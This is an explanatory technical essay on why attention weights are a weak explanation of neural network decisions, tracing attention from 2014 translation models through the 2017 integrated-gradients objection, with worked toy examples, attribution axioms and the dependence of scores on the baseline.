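# Why attention weights are a weak explanation of model decisions

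## How attention came to be read as an explanation, 2014 to 2016

An attention layer is a part of a neural network that merges many vectors into one. It takes a vector for each position in the input, such as each word of a sentence, multiplies each vector by a number between 0 and 1 called its attention weight, and adds the results. Since there is one weight per word and the weights sum to 1, they are easy to draw as a heatmap, such as the text of a film review with the heavily weighted words in dark red. Many researchers have read these heatmaps as showing which words led the network to its decision.

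In 2017, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced a method for scoring the influence of inputs called integrated gradients, objected that attention is only one of several ways a word can affect the output. The dispute has since moved from small recurrent networks to the large language models of 2026. Following it requires some idea of what the early networks computed and what people first claimed that pictures of attention weights showed.

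### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A recurrent network processes a sentence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token has an embedding, a vector learned in training. At step $t$, the network combines the token's embedding $x_t$ with the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, a vector from the previous step, to produce a new hidden state $h_t$. After the last token, the hidden state depends on the whole sentence, so a classifier can use it as a summary.

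A plain recurrent network rewrites its entire hidden state at every step, so traces of early words tend to fade. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), which dates from 1997, adds a second vector that can last longer, the memory cell $c_t$. Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, write one step as

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W^c[x_t; h_{t-1}] + b^c)$$

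$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $W^c$ and $b^c$ are constants fixed by training. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates. Their entries lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes them afresh at each step from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory cell survives, the input gate $i_t$ how much new material enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the cell shows up in the hidden state. If a forget gate stays at 0.95, about 36% of a stored number is still there twenty steps later. At 0.5, about a millionth is.

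So two vectors pass from each step to the next, and both contain information about earlier words. A common variant, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), has similar gates but passes on only the hidden state.

Many of the networks discussed here are bidirectional. A bidirectional LSTM is a pair of LSTMs, one running from the first word to the last and the other from the last to the first. The network joins their two hidden states at each position into one longer vector. The vector at the fifth word therefore depends on the words both before and after it.

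### Attention in translation

Early neural translation systems used one recurrent network, the encoder, to compress the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and a second, the decoder, to produce the translation from that vector. A single vector did not represent long sentences well. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) kept the encoder's vector for every source word and let the decoder use a different mixture of these vectors for each word of the translation.

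Let $h_j$ be the encoder's vector at source position $j$, and $s_{i-1}$ the decoder's hidden state just before it produces the $i$-th word of the translation. A small network, trained together with the rest, first gives each source position a score:

$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j)$$

A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that are positive and sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

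and the layer's output is the weighted sum

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j.$$

(This $c_i$, the context vector, has nothing to do with the LSTM's memory cell, though the literature uses the same letter for both.)

In an invented example, the words of the source sentence "the man slept" get scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The context vector is 67% the vector at "the", 24% the vector at "man" and 9% the vector at "slept". Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights. Softmax weights also always add up to 1, even when no position holds anything useful.

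On English-to-French translation, Bahdanau and colleagues' method raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words. Its performance held steady on long sentences, where the old model's dropped sharply. They also printed four grids of attention weights, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and brighter cells for larger weights. Most of the bright cells lie along the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order. In "European Economic Area", where the order differs, *zone* is aligned with "Area", and the next two French words with "Economic" and then "European". For the *l'* of *l'homme*, the weight is split between "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

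People took these grids to show which words the model had used, partly because they looked much like the alignment tables of older statistical translation systems, where an alignment did mean that one word was the translation of another. Bahdanau and colleagues encouraged the comparison by describing $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that a target word is "aligned to, or translated from" a source word. They also said the grids showed which source positions were considered more important. Readers who knew some French could check the alignments and see that they were right. The name "attention" probably encouraged this reading too.

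In the same paper, each $h_j$ comes from a bidirectional network, so it holds information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around position $j$. This fits the reading less well, because a bright cell at "Area" means that the decoder gave a large weight to the vector at that position, which also holds information about other words.

### From alignments to reasons

Over the next two years, heatmaps spread to tasks with no word-by-word alignment to check them against. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba et al., 2015) applied attention to regions of a photograph while an LSTM wrote a caption. The paper listed the ability to visualise what the model "sees" as an advantage, and used the maps to diagnose wrong captions.

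Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues went further in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), writing that attention let them visualise the "inference process" of networks that answered fill-in-the-blank questions about news articles. On the CNN articles, their attention model answered 63.0% of test questions correctly, while a version with uniform weights answered only 39.4%. This gap is good evidence that the network needed its attention layer for the task. It is weaker evidence that any single heatmap explains an answer, and Hermann and colleagues warned that each token's vector already includes context from distant parts of the text.

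In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) made the same claim about classification, where the output is a single label. They built a network with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences of a document. They said that attention offers insight into "which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision", and printed restaurant reviews with the words shaded blue and the sentences red. They also plotted every weight that the word "good" received in a test set of Yelp reviews. The weights were mostly low in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, while those for "bad" showed the reverse pattern, showing that the weights respond to context. But attention made much less difference to accuracy than it had in question answering. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with a plain average,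 accuracy on the 2013 Yelp reviews fell only from 68.2% to 67.0%. A heatmap of the reviews looks as informative as a heatmap of a news article, even though the network could do nearly as well without the weights it shows.

In medicine, *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) predicted heart failure from patients' past visits and offered clinicians the attention weights as the reason for each prediction. Unlike most other work, it recognized that the recurrence in a standard attention model's hidden states hinders interpretation. RETAIN therefore computes each visit's vector from that visit alone and uses recurrent networks only to compute the weights. It was almost as accurate as an ordinary recurrent network, with an AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks cases above non-cases) of 0.8705 against 0.8706. However, its formula for how much a diagnosis code contributes holds the attention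 weights fixed, whereas in the running model a different code would change the weights too.

The clearest early caution came from Rocktäschel and colleagues, whose network judged whether one sentence follows from another. They printed attention heatmaps and discussed them with some enthusiasm, but told readers to interpret them with care, because the final decision also used the LSTM's last hidden state, which bypasses the attention layer. In one example, the two sentences were unrelated and the weights fell on function words. Softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so they had to go somewhere even when no word was relevant. The researchers suspected that the network had based its decision on the last hidden state.

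Later work tended to drop cautions of this sort. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", adding in the same sentence that this held at least for tasks with an alignment between input and output, like translation or summarisation. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) quoted the claim as the common view of the field but left out the qualification. Researchers continued to read weights as importance even after the dispute that paper started. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022), for example, describes each weight as "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is".

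### Ways of measuring what mattered

Checking a heatmap requires another measure of importance. An attribution is a set of scores for how much each input contributed to a particular output. Attention weights are one possible attribution, and most of the alternatives come from two older ideas.

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes slightly. A word's embedding has many entries, so its gradient is a vector, which researchers reduce to one number by taking either its length or its dot product with the embedding. These two methods can rank inputs differently. For example, if a model computes $y = 5a + b$ and the input is $a = 0$, $b = 3$, the gradient is 5 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so the output is more sensitive to $a$. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 for $a$ and 3 for $b$, which is how much each added to the output.

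Ablation means removing or replacing a part of the input or network and measuring how much the output changes. Leave-one-out is the ablation of a single token. Li and colleagues, who called it erasure, ran it on models that classify film reviews, and some of the scores were negative. For instance, the model did better on "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" when "bonehead" was removed. An attention weight can't show this, because it is never below zero. Ablation can also mislead, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, because a sentence with a word missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

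Any of these scores should be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model computed. Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. The French alignments were plausible, and Bahdanau and colleagues judged them by whether they agreed with a bilingual reader's intuition. But a model can reach a sensible answer in a strange way, in which case a faithful explanation would look implausible.

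### Routes from a word to the output

A route is a chain of computations inside the network that leads from an input token to the output. An LSTM with attention has several kinds:

- **Direct.** The token affects the hidden state at its own position, which enters the weighted sum and so reaches the output.
- **Through neighbours.** The token affects the hidden state and memory cell, which carry its influence to other positions. It enters the weighted sum as part of *their* vectors.
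- **Through the weights.** The token affects the scores, and with them the shares that all positions get.
- **Around attention.** The token affects a hidden state or memory cell that reaches the output without passing through the weighted sum.

The last kind depends on the design. Rocktäschel and colleagues feed the last hidden state directly into the decision. Xu and colleagues set the caption network's first hidden state and memory cell from an unweighted average over the whole image, and Bahdanau and colleagues start the decoder from one of the encoder's hidden states. In the simple classifiers that Jain and Wallace later tested, the final layer receives only the weighted sum, so no information can bypass attention, but the other three kinds remain.

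A heatmap makes it easy to confuse where the attention layer reads from with which inputs caused the output. The weights show exactly where the layer reads from, because they are the numbers it multiplies by. But as Bastings and Filippova put it, they describe a single point in the computation, and by then the vectors may have mixed in information from other inputs.

One restaurant review in Yang and colleagues says "I don't even like scallops", then calls the ones served amazing. The sentence about disliking scallops got little weight, and the researchers concluded that their model had recognised the review as positive and chosen to ignore that sentence. The weight does show that the top layer took little from the vector at that sentence. But a bidirectional network had already run over all the sentences, so the vectors for neighbouring sentences could also contain information from it. Testing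 whether the sentence affected the rating would require deleting it and running the model again.

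## The 2017 objection that attention is one route among several

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raised the objection in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, a paper about integrated gradients that discusses attention only in the last paragraph of its related-work section. They point out that in an LSTM with attention, "there are many ways for an input token to influence an output token", and they name the memory cell, the recurrent (hidden) state and attention. They warn that people might use attention in place of attributions now that it has become popular, which would ignore the other two routes and give an incomplete picture.

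The 2017 paper doesn't test this objection experimentally. It does apply integrated gradients to an LSTM translation system, which turned "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren". Most of the credit for "und" went to "and", and most of the credit for "morgen" to "morning". The paper describes this result as intuitive but doesn't compare it with the system's attention weights. Those weights might well have shown the same alignment, so the example doesn't show whether attention leaves out anything important. An earlier version of the work, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), applied the method to an LSTM language model and reviewed rival methods without mentioning attention.

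### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. An attribution should score each token by how much it contributed to the output.
2. In an LSTM with attention, a token can affect the output through the memory cell, the hidden state and the attention layer.
3. Attention weights describe only what happens in the attention layer.
4. So attention weights alone are an incomplete attribution.

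Step 1 follows from the paper's definition of an attribution, though the paragraph doesn't state it. A researcher who only wants to know which positions the attention layer reads from can reject step 1, and then the objection doesn't apply. Step 2 is a fact about the architecture that anyone can check against the equations.

The objection shows that an attention heatmap is incomplete, but a heatmap can leave out a lot of influence and still rank every token correctly. This would happen if the influence through the memory cell and hidden state were spread over the tokens in the same proportions as the attention weights. To show that a heatmap misleads, one also has to show that the other routes carry a good deal of influence and that this influence comes from different tokens. That varies from network to network, so one can't establish it from the architecture alone.

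In most of these networks, the memory cell, hidden state and attention work partly in series, not in parallel as the list in step 2 suggests. The LSTM runs first, and the attention layer reads the hidden states it produces. This strengthens the objection, because the attention weights can mislead even in a network where everything has to pass through the attention layer.

### A two-token example

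A network with two tokens, and a single number for each, is enough to show this. Let the inputs be $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, and let the recurrence carry 80% of the first state over to the second:

$$h_1 = x_1 = 1, \qquad h_2 = x_2 + 0.8\,x_1 = 0.9$$

Hold the attention weights fixed at 0.1 for the first position and 0.9 for the second. The output is then

$$y = 0.1\,h_1 + 0.9\,h_2 = 0.10 + 0.81 = 0.91.$$

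In terms of the tokens, the same output is $y = 0.82\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2$, so token 1 contributes 0.82 and token 2 contributes 0.09. These contributions are unambiguous because the network only adds and multiplies by constants. Deleting token 1 lowers the output by 0.82, and its gradient times its input is also 0.82. Token 1 accounts for 90% of the output, yet its attention weight is a ninth of token 2's. Most of its contribution, 0.72 out of 0.82, comes through the state at the second position.

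The example is a little unfair to attention, because token 2 is also a small number. Without any recurrence, the contributions would be 0.10 and 0.09, and the weights would still rank the tokens the wrong way round. An attention weight doesn't reflect the size of the vector it multiplies, which is a separate problem from the one in the 2017 paper. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, mentions a technique that corrects for it by taking the size of the vectors into account. Changing the second input and the share carried over separates the two problems:

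| Carried over | $x_2$ | Token 1 contributes | Token 2 contributes | Do the weights (0.1, 0.9) rank them correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.09 | No |
| 0% | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | No |
| 0% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Yes, and in exact proportion |
| 80% | 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | Yes, but token 1 supplies 48% of the output |
| 95% | 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 | No |

With equal inputs and no recurrence, the heatmap is exactly right. When the recurrence carries over 80%, the heatmap still ranks the tokens correctly but badly understates token 1. Above about 89%, which an LSTM's forget gate can easily reach, it ranks them in the wrong order.

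### Influence that the weights leave out

The example shows one way for a heatmap to go wrong, which is that the state being attended to already mixes several tokens. In a real LSTM, the extent of the mixing follows from the update rule for the memory cell. If $\tilde{c}_j$ is the new material that arrives at step $j$, applying the rule over and over gives

$$c_t = \sum_{j \le t} \left(i_j \odot f_{j+1} \odot \cdots \odot f_t\right) \odot \tilde{c}_j.$$

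The memory cell is therefore a weighted sum over all the tokens so far. *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (2018) calls this computation, in a simplified LSTM, a "cousin" of self-attention (attention among the positions of a single sequence). Unlike self-attention, it gives each token a separate weight for each entry of the cell. These weights can only shrink as later tokens come in, and they don't have to add up to 1. An LSTM with attention thus has two layers of weighting, and the usual heatmap shows only the upper one. As *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models* (2021) puts it, attention can at best give an attribution at the attention layer, not at the layers below.

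Mixing might also explain a result from machine translation. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention weights with word alignments from a standard statistical tool. For five language directions, including English to German, the source word with the highest weight was the aligned word between 72% and 78% of the time. For German to English, the figure was 14.9%. In the paper's example sentence, every weight appeared to be off by one position, but the translations were good. The paper doesn't explain the shift, but because the encoder was recurrent, the neighboring vector may have held the information the decoder needed.

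A mismatch between attention and word alignment doesn't prove that mixing caused it, however. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) found that attention often departs from alignment because it picks up context words that affect the translation of the current word. When a model translates a verb, for instance, attending to the subject may be useful. This explanation seems less natural when attention is consistently off by one position.

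Influence can also bypass the attention layer. In the original translation model of Bahdanau and colleagues, the final layer combines the context vector, the decoder's previous hidden state, and the embedding of the word the decoder has just produced. The attention weights for the next word enter only through the context vector, but the other two vectors also contain information about the source sentence. The decoder updates its hidden state with every context vector, so a source word that got a large weight three steps ago can still affect the next word even if its current weight is close to zero.

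Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, made much the same objection that year and, unlike Sundararajan and colleagues, backed it with examples. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that takes a value inside the network and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the inputs that produced it. In one example, the model translated a Chinese sentence about the Pakistani president winning votes of confidence in the senate and the house, but it left out the house and ended the translation too early. At that point, the attention weights correctly highlighted the Chinese word for "house". But when the researchers traced the context vector back to the source words, the end-of-sentence marker counted for more than "house", which looks like mixing. In the last layer, the strongest influences were that marker and "senate", the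 English word the model had just written, whose influence bypassed attention.

In another of their examples, the Chinese sentence said there would be no development to speak of, but the model translated it as "we will talk about development". Both the attention weights and the relevance scores were highest for the Chinese word for "not", so someone reading the heatmap would think the model had dealt with the negation. Ding and colleagues suggest that the English words "will talk" may have determined what came next. These are a handful of sentences from one Chinese–English model, and the analysis is only as reliable as layer-wise relevance propagation, which is itself an attribution method. But they illustrate how the 2017 argument would apply in practice.

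Finally, a token can affect the output by changing the attention weights. The two-token example holds the weights fixed, but a real network computes them from the hidden states. Suppose that a sentence has three words, that the first gets almost no weight, and that the states at the other two positions would contribute 1 and −1 to the output before weighting. With one choice of first word, the scores at those positions are 2 and 0, so the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12 and the output is about 0.76. With another first word, the recurrence swaps the scores, and the output is about −0.76. This is possible because hidden states are vectors, so the first word can change the entries used for scoring without changing those used for the output. Changing the first word therefore reverses the sign of the output, although heatmaps of both cases would show almost no weight on that word.

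Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* that the weights themselves may carry extra information that later layers learn to use, an effect they call a combinatorial shortcut. They offer this as one root cause of the large weights that networks sometimes put on commas and full stops. For example, a network could put most of its weight on a comma when a review is positive and on a full stop when it is negative. The final layer could then use the vector it received to tell positive reviews from negative ones, although the punctuation has nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion.

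Kerg, Kanuparthi and colleagues (2020), in *Untangling tradeoffs between recurrence and self-attention in neural networks*, worked out the mathematics for a recurrent network that attends to its own earlier hidden states. In a common version, the network adds its hidden state $h_k$ to the context vector $c_k$ to get a combined state $s_k$. If $\alpha_{j,k}$ is the weight that position $j$ gets at step $k$, and $e_{j,k}$ is the score behind it, then

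$$\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial h_j} = \mathbf{1}_{j=k}\, I + \alpha_{j,k}\, I + \alpha_{j,k}\,(h_j - c_k)\,\frac{\partial e_{j,k}}{\partial h_j}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}_{j=k}$ is 1 when $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. The first term is influence that goes around attention. The second is the attention weight, which is what a heatmap shows. The third is the effect of changing the weights, and it grows with the distance between $h_j$ and the average that the layer is already producing.

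This formula holds the other hidden states fixed, so it leaves out mixing. Kerg and colleagues include mixing by adding up the products along every chain of steps from one state to another. For two states $k$ steps apart, the sum has $2^k$ terms, or 1,024 for ten steps, and only one of them is the direct link through attention. Many of the others may be tiny, so the number of terms is a poor measure of how much influence the heatmap misses.

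### Where the argument loses force

How much the other routes matter depends partly on distance. In the two-token example, the recurrence passes on 80% at each step, so only about 11% would be left after ten steps. Kerg and colleagues tested networks on reproducing a string of symbols after a long delay. An LSTM without attention, trained with a delay of 100 steps, scored 99% at that delay but only 48% at 400 steps. A plain recurrent network with attention scored 99% at both. Over long distances, then, most of the information probably travels through the attention layer, which would make the weights a fair guide to which stretch of the input it came from. The weights are less reliable for telling neighbouring words apart, because recurrence is strongest over short distances.

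Designers can also remove the recurrence below the attention layer, as Choi and colleagues did for medical records with RETAIN. *LiDDA* (2025) describes a similar choice in LinkedIn's system for dividing credit for a customer's action among the marketing contacts that came before it. The team first tried attention on top of a recurrent network, but the credit was heavily skewed towards the last few contacts, as one would expect if the last hidden states already summarise everything before them. They then applied attention directly to the inputs, and the resulting credits differed negligibly from those of a second measure, which they call incremental propensity. This is one comparison within one company's system, but the 2017 argument gives no reason to expect a large gap when attention is applied directly to the inputs.

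The argument shows that attention can mislead, but not how often. Researchers began to measure that in 2019, and the results differ by type of model. In large language models, for instance, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) got good attributions from attention weights by fitting them to ablation results, though the method misses interactions between tokens. Some later work nonetheless treats the 2017 paragraph as sufficient reason not to use attention. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!*, a study of automatic essay scoring, Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) cite it to explain why they chose integrated gradients over attention.

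Bastings and Filippova defend that choice without relying on any claim about how often attention fails. They argue that a developer who wants to know which inputs mattered can use methods designed for that purpose, which typically take into account the whole computation from the embeddings to the output. Computing a gradient takes one extra line of code and one backward pass through the network, so convenience is a poor reason to prefer attention. This argument is better for practical purposes, but it holds only if the alternatives are accurate. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some of them have proved unreliable, and that one score per token can explain a deep network only in a very narrow sense.

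## How integrated gradients counts every route

Integrated gradients scores a token by averaging many gradients, each of which already includes every route from the token to the output. It computes these gradients at artificial inputs along a line from an uninformative baseline to the real input, running the whole network on each one. Papers on the method call this line a "path", and the name "interpolation path" distinguishes it from a route through the network.

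### The chain rule adds up the routes

The chain rule gives the gradient of an output with respect to an input by multiplying the rates of change along each route between them and adding the products. In the two-token network where the recurrence carries 80% of the first state into the second, token 1 affects the output directly at a rate of 0.1 and through the second state at a rate of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so its gradient is 0.1 + 0.72 = 0.82.

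In a real network the attention weights depend on the tokens too. Let $\alpha_j$ be the weight at position $j$, and $v_j$ the number that the vector there would add to the output at full weight. Then $y = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, and the product rule gives

$$\frac{dy}{dx_1} = \sum_j \alpha_j \frac{dv_j}{dx_1} + \sum_j v_j \frac{d\alpha_j}{dx_1}.$$

The sum with $dv_j/dx_1$ covers the direct route and the routes through neighbouring positions, because that derivative is nonzero wherever the recurrence has carried information from token 1. The sum with $d\alpha_j/dx_1$ covers the routes through the weights. A network with a route around attention, such as Rocktäschel and colleagues', adds one more term.

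The gradient also includes the route through the LSTM's memory cell. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) expands the derivative of one LSTM state with respect to the previous one into five terms: one for each of the three gates, one for the new material, and one for the part of the memory cell that carries over. Over many steps, these terms multiply out into a huge number of chains. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, adds them up in a single backward pass without listing them.

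So a plain gradient already deals with the 2017 complaint about missing routes. Its weakness lies elsewhere.

### Why one gradient is not enough

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output therefore rises steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. A gradient measures only the effect of a small change in the input. At $x = 2$ such a change has no effect, so the gradient is 0, and so is the gradient times the input, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

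The outputs of trained networks flatten out in much the same way, an effect researchers call saturation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of an image classifier as a baseline image gradually turns into a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely moves.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole interpolation path instead. The gradient of $f$ is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in the input, which is 2, gives a score of 1.

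Averaging also helps when either of two inputs is enough to produce the output. For example, a review might contain two favorable adjectives, either of which would make it positive. Suppose the output is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ and both inputs are 1. Both gradients are 0. Leave-one-out also gives both inputs 0, because removing either one leaves the output at 1. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.5.

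### The formula, the sum and the check

For a network $F$ with input $x$ and baseline $x'$, the score of the $i$-th entry of the input is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + r\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dr$$

where $r$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. (Most papers write $\alpha$ for $r$, which has nothing to do with attention weights.) A token's score is the sum over the entries of its embedding.

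A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each point takes one forward and one backward run of the network. The method needs no change to the network itself.

The exact scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the sum of the scores is the integral of the output's rate of change along the interpolation path. The scores are therefore in the same units as the output. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score for one molecule and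 all other pairs contributed −3%.

Completeness also provides a way to check the approximation, because $m$ is too small if the scores don't add up to roughly the right total. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%. Their LSTM translation system needed 100 to 1,000 steps because the network is highly nonlinear. For its baseline, they set every token's embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. Each word piece of the German output has its own probability and needs its own attribution, so an alignment grid for a long sentence takes much longer to produce than an attention heatmap.

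Passing the check shows that the sum has converged, but not that the baseline was sensible or that the total was attributed to the right tokens.

### A token that switches another off

Attention weights are at their most misleading when a token gets a large weight and contributes nothing directly. Suppose an attention layer reads two tokens, each with a single number. Token 1 has a score of 0 and a value vector (the vector that the layer multiplies by the attention weight) of $x_1$. Token 2 has a score of $x_2$ and an empty value vector. After the softmax, token 1's weight is $1/(1 + e^{x_2})$, so the output is

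$$y = \frac{x_1}{1 + e^{x_2}}.$$

With $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = \ln 9$, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and $y = 0.1$. Token 2 affects the output only by reducing token 1's weight.

With zeros as the baseline, the output starts at 0, and the scores must add up to 0.1. Token 1 gets

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 \frac{dr}{1 + 9^{r}} = 1 - \frac{\ln 5}{\ln 9} \approx 0.27$$

which leaves about −0.17 for token 2. Even this tiny network needs a fair number of steps. With 20, the approximate scores add up to 0.085, which is 15% too low. With 300 they add up to 0.099.

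| Measure | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Attention weight times value | 0.10 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.27 | −0.17 |
| Change when the token is set to zero | 0.10 | −0.40 |

Token 2 lowers the output, and integrated gradients correctly gives it a negative attribution. A reader of the heatmap would think token 2 was the main reason for the output, while multiplying its weight by its value makes it look irrelevant.

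Integrated gradients also gives token 2 less than half the effect that ablation does. Setting token 2 to zero raises the output by 0.4, from 0.1 to 0.5. Ablation measures token 2's effect while token 1 is fully present, but along the interpolation path token 1 is only partly present, so there is less for token 2 to suppress. Both numbers are correct, but only ablation shows what would happen without token 2. Judged by ablation, the attention weights rank the tokens correctly by size of effect and miss only the sign.

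### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms because they could think of no experiment that separated errors in an attribution method from the network's own behavior. An attribution may look odd because the method is faulty or because the network really relied on something odd. When removing highly scored pixels lowers the output, the cause may be that the network has never seen an image with missing pixels.

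Their sensitivity axiom requires a nonzero score for an entry if the input and baseline differ only in that entry and produce different outputs. Plain gradients violate this axiom at $x = 2$ in the example above, while integrated gradients satisfy it because of completeness. A companion axiom, which economists call dummy, requires a score of zero for any input that doesn't affect the output. Attention weights violate it because a softmax never gives exactly zero.

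Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however they are built. Gradients meet this requirement because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever the intermediate steps. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Ding and colleagues used to examine translation errors, doesn't meet it, and neither does a similar method, DeepLIFT. Both replace derivatives with versions based on larger jumps, for which the chain rule doesn't hold in general. The 2017 paper shows that both methods can give different scores to two equivalent networks.

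Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of networks to be the same weighted sum of each network's attributions. For example, if a model adds twice the output of one network to the output of another, its attributions must be twice the first network's plus the second's. Symmetry requires inputs that play identical roles, such as $x_1$ and $x_2$ in a function of $x_1 + x_2$, to get the same score if they have the same value and the same baseline.

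### What the uniqueness theorems prove

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from baseline to input, but the path can also be curved, and each path gives a different attribution method. The 2017 paper also claims that only these path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and dummy, and that only integrated gradients among them preserves symmetry. Later work has corrected both claims.

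Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, showed that the claim about the four axioms is false as stated. The claim came from economics, where it concerned how to divide the cost of a joint project among the participants. There, more demand never lowers the cost, so nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as an input grows, so its scores can legitimately be negative. Allowing negative scores also allows interpolation paths that double back on themselves, which the economic theorem excludes. They repaired the result by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input.

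The repaired theorem still allows any method that averages over interpolation paths that don't double back. One such method is the Shapley value, which moves the inputs from baseline to real value one at a time, records how much the output changes each time, and averages these changes over every possible order. For the switching token it gives 0.30 and −0.20, close to the values from integrated gradients.

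Symmetry doesn't single out the straight line either. It applies only when two inputs have equal values and equal baselines, so a method can satisfy it by following the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, add the requirement that a change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the scores unchanged. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies both requirements among those that use one interpolation path without doubling back. The paper also includes three other uniqueness theorems based on different sets of axioms.

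How convincing this is depends on the axioms, and some cases are a matter of taste. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3 and a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". For $x_1^{100} x_2$ with both inputs at 2 and the same baseline, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101 and the Shapley value gives it half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the uneven split fairer but doubt that a single best method exists. They also point out that integrated gradients is undefined for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ when both inputs go from 0 to 1 together, because the gradient is undefined at every point on the interpolation path.

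Anyone who accepts one of these sets of axioms must also accept integrated gradients. But none of the theorems guarantees that a word's score will match how much the model's output changes when someone deletes that word.

### Dependence on the baseline

Scores can be very different depending on the baseline. In the switching example, a baseline that already includes token 2 gives 0.10 to token 1 and 0 to token 2. If only token 2 is missing from the baseline, token 1 gets 0 and token 2 gets −0.40, the same score ablation gives token 2.

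*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example. Suppose a patient has a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal, and the baseline is zero for every measurement. The formula multiplies by the difference from the baseline, so blood sugar gets a score of 0. In the same way, black pixels score 0 when the baseline is a black image, even if the object in the picture is black.

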